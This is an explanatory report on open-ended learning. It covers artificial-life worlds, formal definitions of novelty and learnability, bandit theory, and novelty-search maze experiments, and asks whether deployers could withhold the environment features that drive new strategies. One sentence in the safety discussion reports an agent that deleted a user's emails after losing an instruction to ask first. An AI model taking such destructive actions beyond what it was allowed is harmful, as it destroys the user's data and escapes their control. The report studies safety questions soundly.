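# Which environments keep producing new strategies, and whether those features can be withheld from deployed AI

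## What open-endedness is and why the environment matters

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and still make sense to an observer. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human culture and technology are others. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them in software, have tried to write open-ended programs. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem later, many hoping that such a program would make discoveries nobody had thought to ask for.

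Most programs that learn or search stop when they have solved the problem a programmer gave them or are no longer improving. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast this with life on Earth, which they treat as one run of one algorithm. It began with something like a single bacterial cell, and over several billion years it has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone. It adds that most scientists assume evolution is still open-ended. They infer this from its mechanisms, since all those that produced past novelty are, as far as anyone knows, still at work.

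### An agent, a floor and four blocks

A small example can introduce the vocabulary. A software agent stands on a five-by-five grid of squares that also holds four identical blocks. The agent can step to a neighbouring square, pick up a block, and put a block down on an empty square. It receives a reward whenever the four blocks form a straight line.

The agent is the learner, which changes its behaviour in response to results. Its environment is everything it acts on and everything that sends it observations or rewards: the floor, the blocks, the rule about straight lines, and any other agent on the same floor. A strategy (called a "policy" in most technical writing) is a rule that says what to do after each possible series of observations, such as "carry the nearest loose block to the end of the longest row". An artifact is anything the process produces that somebody looks at. Here it could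 be the layouts of blocks or the strategies the agent learns during training. The observer is the person or program that looks at the artifacts and tries to predict the next ones.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A process is open-ended if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. They are novel if there are always later artifacts that are harder to predict from what the observer knew at an earlier time. They are learnable if seeing more of the past artifacts makes the coming ones easier to predict.

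Novelty is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be learnable. An agent that drops blocks at random will surprise an observer for a long time but teach them almost nothing. Packard and colleagues describe a deliberately simple model by Hintze that generates new entities endlessly, although they are all statistically similar. *TerraLingua* (2026) found the same problem in a population of language-model agents that make artifacts. Two experimental conditions, Abundance and Artifact Cost, had higher rates of novelty than another, Inert, but their artifacts scored little or no higher on a combined measure of complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.60 for Inert). The extra novelty was mostly noise, because later artifacts did not build on earlier ones.

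There are 12,650 ways to arrange four identical blocks on the floor's twenty-five squares. The agent will eventually find a quick way to make a line from any of these arrangements, and then it will have nothing more to find. A cleverer agent would only reach that point sooner. This limit comes from the environment, which is the main reason to look for the sources of novelty there as well as in the learning algorithm.

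### From digital organisms to generated environments

Much of the field's history consists of running into that limit, starting with artificial worlds. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes Tierra, which Thomas Ray published in 1991. In Tierra, short programs that copy themselves share one computer memory, and their only goals are to survive and replicate. Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. Evolution then produced parasites and, in the arms race that followed, hyperparasites. Other worlds, including Avida, Polyworld and Geb, ranged from evolving computer code to simulated creatures that fought each other. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", a set of measurements of how open-ended such worlds were. Geb later met the highest standard on these measurements, but few people found this satisfying. According to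 Stanley and colleagues, anyone watching these worlds could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, but not much else.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, works without simulating a miniature Earth. It can be applied in any domain, and it selects candidates for being different from what the search has already found. It has produced working solutions to practical problems, but Lehman, Stanley and colleagues wrote that such algorithms stop producing anything interesting within days because the domains contain only a narrow set of possibilities. For example, once a search has visited every place in a maze, it can still generate increasingly jittery paths, but these are of little interest.

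One way past this limit is to let an algorithm generate the environments too. Stanley and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Jonathan Brant and Stanley in which mazes evolve and grow more complex alongside the agents that solve them. POET (2019), the best-known early system of this kind, alters the terrain while simulated walkers learn to cross it. AdA (2023) trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion variants of its tasks. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's novelty still began to level off after about a month of training. They expect POET to reach a plateau (the point at which a process still runs but produces nothing new) once its agents can cross every terrain that its parameters can describe. When an algorithm generates the environments, the limit is set by the code that describes all the possible environments instead of by a single environment.

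Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's levelling-off to the size of the agent's neural network as well as to the task space. Enlarging either one let the agent handle a wider range of environments, but a richer environment doesn't help an agent whose network has no capacity left.

### Who wants the answer

People who build such systems see a plateau as a failure. Stanley and colleagues hoped for endless new designs, music and mathematical proofs, and thought open-endedness might lead to general artificial intelligence, since evolution had produced human intelligence that way. Investors have since put large sums into the idea. Recursive Superintelligence, a company with fewer than thirty staff, announced in May 2026 that the fastest path to superintelligence runs through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation", according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth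 with $650M raise* (2026). One of its co-founders, Tim Rocktäschel, also co-wrote the definition of open-endedness given above. In a press release that Amazon published in July 2026, Recursive describes a cycle in which its AI proposes ideas, runs experiments, validates the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. These are a company's statements about its own prospects, so they are good evidence that builders want continuing novelty but no evidence that anyone can achieve it.

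A different group wants to know the options beforehand. Some draw up hazard lists, which name the ways a system could do harm. Others write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, or commitments to take a specific action if a given capability appears. All of these documents depend on someone having thought of the danger before it arises.

The block layouts are easy to check in advance. Suppose one of the twenty-five squares is in front of a fire exit. An inspector can go through the 12,650 layouts and forbid the 2,024 that have a block on that square. An environment is enumerable if, as here, someone can list its options and check them in advance with the resources available. If the agent can also glue blocks together into new objects, and glue those objects into others, the inspector's list soon becomes incomplete because it leaves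 out layouts that use the new objects.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an argument about certification. Suppose *h*(*A*) is the harm a future artifact *A* would do, and *M*ₜ is what the observer can predict at time *t*. The estimated risk is the expected harm given that knowledge, *R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ], and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if *R*ₜ(*A*) is at most some threshold ε. One artifact may pass while a later one from the same process exceeds ε. A certificate issued today therefore covers only today's artifacts, and someone has to keep renewing it as long as the process continues.

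The argument holds for any process that really is open-ended, but the incidents that Sheth and colleagues offer as early signs are weaker support. In one, an OpenClaw agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, began deleting the user's emails after it had lost an earlier instruction to ask first. A careful hazard list could have included this failure, because the agent did not invent anything.

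Some people belong to both groups. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms carry their own risks because they can surprise us. He works on them anyway because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks and thinks somebody will build self-improving AI in any case. He also points out that researchers already use such algorithms to search for surprising capabilities and failures in existing models. Open-ended algorithms can therefore help researchers add to a list of known hazards, as well as make that list out of date.

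### The two questions

The first question is which features of an environment keep new strategies appearing. The second is whether the people who deploy an AI system can deliberately leave those features out of its environment, and what they would give up by doing so. In this report, "withholding" means deliberately leaving those features out.

The two questions are related but require different kinds of evidence. Building an environment that keeps producing new strategies requires a set of features that are sufficient together, while stopping it requires removing only one necessary feature. Removing a feature that merely helps slows the process, so new strategies still appear, but later.

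A plateau also doesn't guarantee a usable list. AdA has a finite number of tasks, but a person viewing one per second would need almost 800 years to see them all. A computer could do it faster, but someone would first have to specify what it should look for.

Forecasting may be another way to know the options. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, and they give reasons on both sides. Small changes early in such a process can have large, unforeseeable effects much later, but many different runs may still converge on similar high-level outcomes. Biologists have argued over the same point since Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the history of life were replayed, and Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence so far too mixed to support a straightforward conclusion. While the evidence remains mixed, nobody can rely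 on forecasts instead of withholding.

To illustrate what withholding might sacrifice, they compare two societies that both want to develop some technology. In one, scientists follow their own interests and share everything, including findings that could help make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. The comparison provides no measurements, but it conveys why withholding would probably sacrifice some progress.

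### Five candidate features

Five features recur in the research as candidates for what keeps novelty coming:

1. Room for new forms: the environment sets no low ceiling on how large or complex an artifact can become.
2. Opportunities created by the inhabitants: what one inhabitant makes or becomes gives others something new to use.
3. New tasks matched to ability: the learner keeps meeting problems that lie just beyond what it can already do.
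4. Knowledge entering from outside: information that was not there at the start keeps arriving.
5. Other learners: the environment contains agents that change their own strategies, so that the best reply to them changes too.

Room is the most obvious candidate, though it is not enough by itself. On the floor, it might mean more squares or permission to stack blocks to any height. Packard and colleagues report a distinction by Rasmussen and Sibani that suggests why room matters: exploration in machine learning searches a space of fixed size, while evolution enlarges the space as it goes. But *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that neither an infinite set of actions nor unbounded rewards is sufficient, because the learner must also keep acquiring useful information about its environment. In an endless corridor where each step forward earns a larger reward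 than the last, for example, the rewards have no limit, but the learner needs no more information once it has learned to keep walking.

In nature, organisms do much of the work of enlarging their environment. Stanley and colleagues give the example of trees, which were one way to survive and, as a side effect, made it possible to live as a giraffe. A staircase of blocks can play the same role for agents that can climb, because later agents can build from the top of it. An artifact that is useful mainly because later ones can build on it is called a stepping stone.

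Something has to generate tasks that match the agent's ability, and often it is another program. That program might assign a line of three blocks, then a square, then an arch, moving on only when the agent is ready. Hughes and colleagues consider this a strong approach to open-endedness, as long as the tasks remain challenging and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues argue for drawing on outside knowledge because a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot stay novel forever to an observer who can model that dataset. The observer will eventually learn everything the data can teach. Hughes and colleagues point to the internet, which people keep adding to, as an environment where agents could keep finding new tasks.

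The last candidate feature is the presence of other learning agents. If a second agent on the floor is rewarded for breaking up lines, the first agent's quick method stops working. The first may learn to build in a corner, the second may learn to guard the corners, and neither can settle on a final strategy while the other is still learning. This kind of competition has helped programs reach or pass human level at StarCraft and Stratego. The second agent also creates new tasks for the first, and the blocks it leaves behind are new opportunities, so adding a learner to an environment seldom changes only one of the five features.

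## Formal tests of whether an environment is open-ended

Nobody can run a process forever to check whether it stops producing new things, so researchers have looked for definitions precise enough to let them prove something about a process, or at least measure it while it runs. Several recent papers start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires a process to produce artifacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer.

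### The observer's prediction error

Suppose a system produces one artifact at each time step. An observer builds a statistical model from every artifact up to time *t* and uses it to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time *T*. A loss, written ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how wrong the prediction is.

Hughes and colleagues put two conditions on the loss:

Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

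Learnability: for every *T*, and for every *t* and *t′* with *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

E is the average over any randomness in the system, which one could estimate by running many identical copies of it. The novelty condition requires that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at time *t*, every artifact after *t* is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. The learnability condition requires that seeing more of the history before a given artifact always improves the observer's prediction of it.

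A machine that tosses a fair coin once a day and publishes the full record of tosses so far satisfies both conditions. Its artifact on day 10 is a string of ten results. An observer who last looked on day 2 knows the first two and can only guess the other eight. If the loss is the number of bits the observer lacks, it is 8 here, and *T* − *t* in general for an observer who last looked on day *t* and is predicting the artifact of day *T*.

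| Last day seen | Loss for day 10 | Loss for day 11 | Loss for day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Day 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Day 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss increases along each row, so the records are novel, and decreases down each column, so they are learnable. The machine is therefore open-ended under the definition, even though it only adds one toss a day to a list.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the choice of loss. Hughes and colleagues leave the word "interesting" out of their definition because they think the loss already defines the interesting parts of an artifact as those the observer wants to predict. In their example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers tries to anticipate the methods but ignores the font. The observer must choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could leave the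 papers unread, invent a separate line of research, and call the laboratory open-ended because of it.

The learnability condition is strict, since a single misleading paper that made the student's predictions worse would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that lets the loss occasionally rise with experience, as long as the probability of this stays below a small number δ. They also give a version based on compression, in which artifacts are novel if an observer with frozen knowledge needs longer and longer descriptions to record them, and learnable if a longer history makes each description shorter. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

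### Static, switched channels and fixed data

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to a television that shows only random static. At first the observer learns how the light and dark dots are distributed. But every frame comes from the same distribution, so a frame a year ahead is no harder to predict than the next one. The static therefore isn't novel, even though no two frames look the same.

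Now suppose that a remote control keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each with its own kind of static. The television can be novel, because a new channel may surprise the observer, but it isn't learnable, because knowing the earlier channels doesn't help to predict the new one.

A language model trained on a fixed collection of text resembles the first television. The patterns in the text are learnable, since the model learned them, and an observer who can learn them too will eventually know them as well as the model does. The exact words of the model's next answer will still be uncertain, like the exact dots on the screen, but the observer will have nothing more to learn about how the model produces them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such a model is not open-ended to any observer who can model its training data.

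A person may find the model surprising for a very long time, because its training text covers far more than one person can remember. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but add that the model's limits show when the observer concentrates on something narrower, such as tasks that require planning. They were writing about the models of 2024, but the argument about fixed data doesn't depend on how good a particular model is.

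The argument depends on the data being fixed. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions with people. A model's output also depends on the text it receives while in use, and Hughes and colleagues allow that a model could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* places many present systems, including language models with added memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. The argument doesn't settle what happens in those systems, because they keep receiving information after training.

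### One system, several verdicts

Hughes and colleagues use an imagined system that designs aircraft to show how far open-endedness depends on the observer. The system would be open-ended only to a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs new and learn from them. A mouse might find every design new but could learn nothing from it. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand the designs but find nothing new in them.

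The Go program AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against itself, is a real example. During training, it produced a series of strategies that were both novel and learnable to experts. It won with moves that professionals would hardly ever make, and humans could improve their results against it by studying its play. An average player watching AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind, would at some point find its style too strange to learn from. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, and predicted only how often AlphaZero would win against it, would never find anything novel.

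Neither condition requires a system to explore everything it could. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A process can therefore keep surprising experts while missing something an amateur could use, so watching what a system produces may not reveal all its options.

Observers also have limited time, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with a horizon τ, if it meets both conditions at all times before τ. It is infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large τ is. AdA is finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about a month.

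A fixed copy of Wikipedia is also open-ended for someone who reads from the simpler articles to the harder ones, until their memory fills up. A person who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. At that point, more reading no longer makes the next article easier to predict, so learnability fails. Someone who read only about elliptic-curve cryptography would run out of novelty before running out of memory, because they would come to understand every article on the subject.

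Once the observer is specified, people can prove or test whether a system is open-ended, so the verdict isn't arbitrary even though it depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking humans or language models to judge novelty and learnability, or fitting a statistical model to the artifacts as they appear. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Researchers have begun to apply the definition to their own systems. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates and an argument that the method satisfies the definition. Hughes and colleagues also use the definition to argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended.

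### What a finite run can show

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gave a simpler definition a year earlier. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any point in time, the process will later produce something that observer counts as new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things, because each new thing has to be followed by another.

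Such a process need not be interesting. Counting upwards forever qualifies, and so does setting a robot ever higher target speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. The definition of Hughes and colleagues includes the coin-tossing machine but excludes counting for any observer who has worked out the rule, because that observer can predict the millionth number as easily as the next.

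Sigaud and colleagues consider two ways to exclude the trivial cases. One is to use a more demanding observer, who accepts only what is "substantially new". The other is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals. For example, a robot that has practised different speeds might start setting itself goals about where objects are, and later about how they are arranged. They point out that even the second way isn't enough, because a process could also generate trivial kinds of goal without end.

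They also distinguish open-ended learning from continual learning, in which the best agents never stop changing their strategies. An agent could do that by rotating among a few old strategies forever. For example, if one agent builds lines of blocks and another breaks them up, both might keep changing their behaviour for years without doing anything new.

Testing whether a real system is open-ended is harder, because a conclusive test would take forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the distinct goals an agent has discovered or mastered and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the count grows without limit, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it approaches a constant. The result is only a forecast, because a curve that is still rising may flatten later. Someone also has to decide which goals count as distinct.

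In artificial life, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Bedau's activity statistics to a program called the Tree of Life Simulation. They too first had to define the components whose activity to track, and they chose the agents' genes. They report that the simulation is capable of unbounded growth in total cumulative activity. A different choice of component might give a different result. "Unbounded" is also an extrapolation, since every run ends.

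Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that any fixed measure could determine whether a system is open-ended. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways that people's current model of it doesn't cover, so measures based on that model won't capture the new behaviour. They would start with general measures, then devise more specific ones for the innovations that appear. Hughes and colleagues disagree, and think that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important.

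The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hughes and colleagues allow the observer's model to keep learning. But they fix the loss in advance, so the doubt still applies to the loss. Suppose the observer of the block floor predicts only the positions of the four blocks. If the agent starts gluing blocks together, the loss will miss much of what is new. The observer may then find that novelty has stopped when the agent is still producing it in ways nobody is measuring.

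### Information that earns a reward

Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't require an agent to get better at anything. Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy make a similar objection to both definitions in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026). They argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring information that improves its performance. For example, if an agent published a growing record of coin tosses while it played a game, the record would satisfy Hughes and colleagues' definition, but the agent would play no better.

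Zhu and Van Roy instead ask how much an agent has to know to earn a given reward. They study bandits, simple learning problems in which an agent chooses an action at each step and receives a reward. Each action's average reward depends on an unknown quantity θ, which never changes. For a row of slot machines, θ would be the list of their average payouts.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an action must carry if its expected reward is to be at least ρ:

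*B*(ρ) = inf I(θ; *a*), over all ways of choosing an action *a* whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the possible choices reach or approach. I(θ; *a*) is the mutual information between θ and the action, or how much one could learn about θ by seeing the agent's action. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose £1 is in one of two boxes, each equally likely, and the other box is empty. An agent that doesn't know which box holds the money can open either and expect 50p, so the bit-equivalent of 50p is zero. To be certain of getting the £1, it must know which box to open, which takes one bit, or 0.69 nats. A large reward doesn't necessarily require much information, since the agent would still need only one bit if the prize were £1 million.

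Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent over *T* steps by taking the bit-equivalent of its expected reward at each step and averaging the results. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to *T*. The agent must therefore keep reaching reward levels that require more and more information, at a steady pace.

The result of this test still depends on what the agent's designer knows, even though no observer watches the artifacts. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random because the designer is uncertain about it. For a designer who knew θ exactly, every attainable reward would have a bit-equivalent of zero, much as nothing AlphaZero does is novel to the oracle.

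### Why familiar bandits fail

An environment with finitely many actions cannot be open-ended in this sense. If |*A*| is the number of actions, specifying one of them takes at most log |*A*| nats, so no reward level can have a higher bit-equivalent. If the agent on the block floor chose one of the 12,650 layouts and received a score for it, the cap would be log 12,650, or about 9.4 nats (13.6 bits).

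The cap holds no matter how much the agent learns. Suppose each layout's score can be any number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Seeing one score then gives the agent infinitely many decimal places, which count as infinite information about θ. But the agent can use them only to choose a layout, and 13.6 bits are enough to specify that choice.

Infinitely many actions don't make an environment open-ended if the actions are all independent. In an endless row of slot machines, where each machine's average payout is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent has no reason to prefer one untried machine to another. After *T* steps it has tried at most *T* machines, and specifying one of them takes at most log *T* nats. The average bit-equivalent therefore can't exceed log *T*, which is 6.9 nats after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The cap only doubles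 over that interval, while linear growth would multiply the bit-equivalent by a thousand.

The cap is still log *T* even if rewards are unbounded, as when average payouts follow a bell curve and there is no limit to how good a machine the agent may eventually find.

Zhu and Van Roy also rule out some environments in which trying one action provides information about others. In a linear bandit, *d* unknown weights determine the reward of every action. If the rewards contain Gaussian noise and the actions have limited size, the information an agent can gain in *T* steps grows only in proportion to *d* log *T*, because observations soon mostly refine weights the agent already knows fairly well. A Gaussian-process bandit can have infinitely many unknown components, but under the usual assumptions their combined importance is finite, so the later ones hardly matter and the agent learns about them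 too slowly for the environment to qualify.

### An endless row of switches

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does pass, the insatiable linear bandit. It can be pictured as an infinite row of switches. At each step the agent chooses a finite number of switches to turn on. Each of these adds its own value to the reward, and the agent sees only the total, with some noise. The values are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches increase the reward.

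An agent that knows nothing about a switch should leave it off and earn 0. An agent that knows whether the switch helps will turn it on 16% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.083, counting the times it leaves the switch off. Its decision carries 0.44 nats of information. Reward and information both add across switches, so making the right decision for ten switches earns an expected reward of 0.83 and carries 4.4 nats. Another rule might earn the same reward with less information, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that a reward of ρ always requires at least 2ρ nats.

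| Switches the agent has learned about | Expected reward | Least information that could suffice (nats) | Information in the right on–off decisions (nats) | Cap if the agent may use only these switches (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 17 | 44 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 167 | 437 | 693 |

The bit-equivalent of each reward in the table lies between the values in the third and fourth columns. Both values grow in proportion to the number of switches, and there are always more switches to learn about.

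The slot machines also never run out, but an agent can play only one at a time, so knowing about the second-best machine adds nothing to its reward while it plays the best. With the switches, an agent can keep the first hundred set correctly while it learns about the next hundred, and all of them contribute to its reward. The thousandth switch also matters as much as the first, whereas the later components of an ordinary Gaussian-process bandit contribute less and less.

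Some agents don't benefit, such as those that use Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits. The agent draws a guess at θ from its current beliefs and acts as though the guess were true. Each untried switch has a 16% chance of a positive guessed value, so with infinitely many untried switches the agent would want to turn on infinitely many, which the rules forbid. If the agent is restricted to a finite number of switches, its expected reward falls without limit as that number grows, because the untried switches it turns on are worth −1 on average, whatever it guessed.

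An agent confined to the first *M* switches avoids this problem but can improve only up to a limit. It has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible actions, and specifying one of them takes at most *M* log 2 nats. With ten switches, the limit is about 6.9 nats, however long the agent trains. The environment is still open-ended because the limit comes entirely from the restriction on this agent's actions, and another agent could go on improving.

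Restricting the agent to a small number of switches and raising that number over time works. In the schedule Zhu and Van Roy use for their proof, each stage of learning is twice as long as the last, and the number of switches is a small fixed fraction of the current stage's length. The agent's average bit-equivalent then grows in proportion to time, which they prove is the fastest rate of growth any agent can achieve in this environment. They say the method may be fragile in practice because someone has to set the schedule beforehand.

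An environment can also be open-ended when its rewards are bounded. Zhu and Van Roy show this by passing the total from the switches through a logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The agent can come ever closer to a reward of 1, but each step closer requires more information. Their lower bound on the information required is 3.2 nats for an expected reward of 0.9, 7.8 for 0.99 and 12.4 for 0.999. On a graph, the agent's rewards would appear to plateau. An environment can therefore count as open-ended even when the remaining improvements are too small to matter.

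### One choice at a time

The switches never interact, and turning one on doesn't make another available, so the environment contains no stepping stones. The requirement that information earn a reward excludes the agent that keeps a useless record of coin tosses, but an environment that offers the same kind of discovery forever can still meet it.

The theorems also cover only bandits, in which an action affects only the reward at that step and what the agent knows afterwards. An agent in a bandit can't build a staircase and climb it later. No other learner responds to what it does, and no new facts enter the environment, because θ is fixed from the start. The gradual increase in the number of switches resembles a series of tasks matched to ability, but it comes from the agent's method, not the environment. The theorems therefore directly address only one of the five candidate features, room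 for new forms. They show that unlimited room is not enough when the agent can use only one discovery at a time, but can be enough when discoveries add up. Zhu and Van Roy say an important next step is to extend the theory to environments that have states and change over time.

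## Novelty search and the size of the space to explore

An agent in a bandit problem needs information but no skill. Novelty search experiments examine room for new forms in tasks that do require skill, such as steering a robot through a maze. Researchers can open up the maze, leave the search algorithm unchanged, and count how often it still produces a robot that reaches the goal.

### Deception

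Most search algorithms score each candidate by how close it comes to a goal, then build new candidates from the best scorers. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate the weakness of this approach with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around someone's fingers when they pull them apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which a score for progress would penalise. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

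In their main experiment, a simulated robot has to cross a maze in a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to nearby obstacles, four more indicate the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into movement. Goal-directed search scores each robot by its final straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal can therefore outscore one halfway along the correct route, and the search keeps breeding robots that drive into the dead end.

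### How novelty search scores a robot

Novelty search leaves the goal out of the score. It repeats five steps:

1. Run each robot in the maze.
2. Record its behaviour, which in this experiment is only the point where it finishes.
3. Score that behaviour by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier ones.
4. Breed the robots with the highest scores, with small changes to their networks.
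5. Add any behaviour that scores above a threshold to the archive.

Lehman and Stanley call the score sparseness:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here *x* is the robot's behaviour, μ₁ is the most similar other behaviour, μ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. The researchers choose dist, the measure of how much two behaviours differ. For the maze they used the squared distance between end points, with *k* = 15 and a population of 250.

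A smaller example, with *k* = 2 and ordinary distance, shows how the two kinds of score can rank robots differently. Suppose the goal is at (4, 2). Robots A and B finish in a dead end near it, and robot C finishes far away.

| Robot | End point | Distance to the goal | Distances to the other two robots | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | 10 | 5 and 100 | 52.5 |
| B | (13, 14) | 15 | 5 and 95 | 50 |
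| C | (70, 90) | 110 | 95 and 100 | 97.5 |

Goal-directed search ranks A highest, while novelty search ranks C highest. If all three end points go into the archive and a later robot finishes close to C, at (73, 94), its two nearest neighbours are 5 and 100 units away. Its sparseness is therefore only 52.5, and a robot has to finish somewhere else to match C's score.

### Mazes with an outer wall

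Lehman and Stanley ran both kinds of search 40 times on each of two mazes. Both used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so the searches differed only in how they scored the robots. On the easier maze, both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. On the harder maze, where a robot has to move well away from the goal before approaching it, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and goal-directed search in 3. A control that gave robots random scores succeeded in 4, so scoring them by their distance to the goal worked no better than chance.

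Lehman and Stanley had designed both mazes to be deceptive, which favoured novelty search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they then compared the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs each. Novelty search again solved the most, but its success rate fell as the shortest route to the goal grew longer. These routes were 10 to 100 long, and no method reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80.

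### The same maze with two walls missing

Lehman and Stanley also removed two walls from the harder maze, so that a robot could drive out onto unbounded empty ground. Novelty search, which had almost always succeeded with the walls in place, now reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search reached it in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

Robots in a closed maze soon finish in all the places that are easy to reach. After that, a robot can finish somewhere new only by getting around obstacles, so the high scorers tend to be robots that can navigate. On open ground, a robot can finish somewhere new just by leaving in a slightly different direction. It earns a high score and has offspring, but driving across empty ground doesn't prepare them to get around obstacles. Lehman and Stanley expected this before the runs, and the success count is consistent with it. They did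 not report where the robots finished, so the explanation remains an inference.

The number of conceivable behaviours does not explain the failure. In another test in the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, which turned a behaviour from two numbers into 400. Novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before, even though the space of conceivable behaviours was vastly larger. One likely reason, which *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) gives for a similar measure, is that robots can't jump from place to place, so consecutive readings can differ only a little and most conceivable behaviours are impossible. Lehman and Stanley also credit NEAT, which starts with small networks that tend to produce simple paths before it reaches larger ones that produce chaotic paths. The open ground was different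 because robots could reach it without learning to navigate.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports the same weakness more generally, noting that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". It proposes remedying this by letting a person help choose which candidates to breed.

Language-model agents can also produce novelty that leads nowhere, though apparently for another reason. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares agents' solutions to machine-learning engineering tasks with those of human gold medallists. Solutions by GPT-5 (2025) were nearly twice as novel as the medallists', without a matching gain in impact. The researchers found that the agents were exploring the task, not just diverging at random. They attribute the gap partly to the lack of a signal that an approach had reached its ceiling, which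 led agents to keep refining it. The median effect of refinement on impact was zero.

### Other ways past a dead end

Later researchers found that other scores can also overcome deception. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) tested surprise search on mazes. The algorithm predicts where the next generation of robots will finish and gives the highest scores to robots that finish far from all the predictions. To make the predictions, it groups the end points of each of the last two generations into clusters and extends the line from each cluster's earlier centre through its later one.

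On Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, surprise search succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and novelty search in 93. The gap was wider on two more deceptive mazes. Surprise search succeeded 99 times on the first and novelty search 85 times. On the second, they succeeded 67 and 48 times. Goal-directed search never succeeded on either. Gravina and colleagues had tuned both methods for each maze and tried more settings for surprise search, which may have helped it. They then generated 60 new mazes and used the same settings on all of them. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search on 40% of these mazes and fewer on 8%.

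Gravina and colleagues say they lack empirical evidence for why surprise search does better. One suggestion is that it can benefit from returning to places it has already visited, while novelty search penalises going back. All their mazes were closed, so the results don't show how surprise search would perform in open space, where a robot could probably deviate from a prediction as easily as it could find an empty spot.

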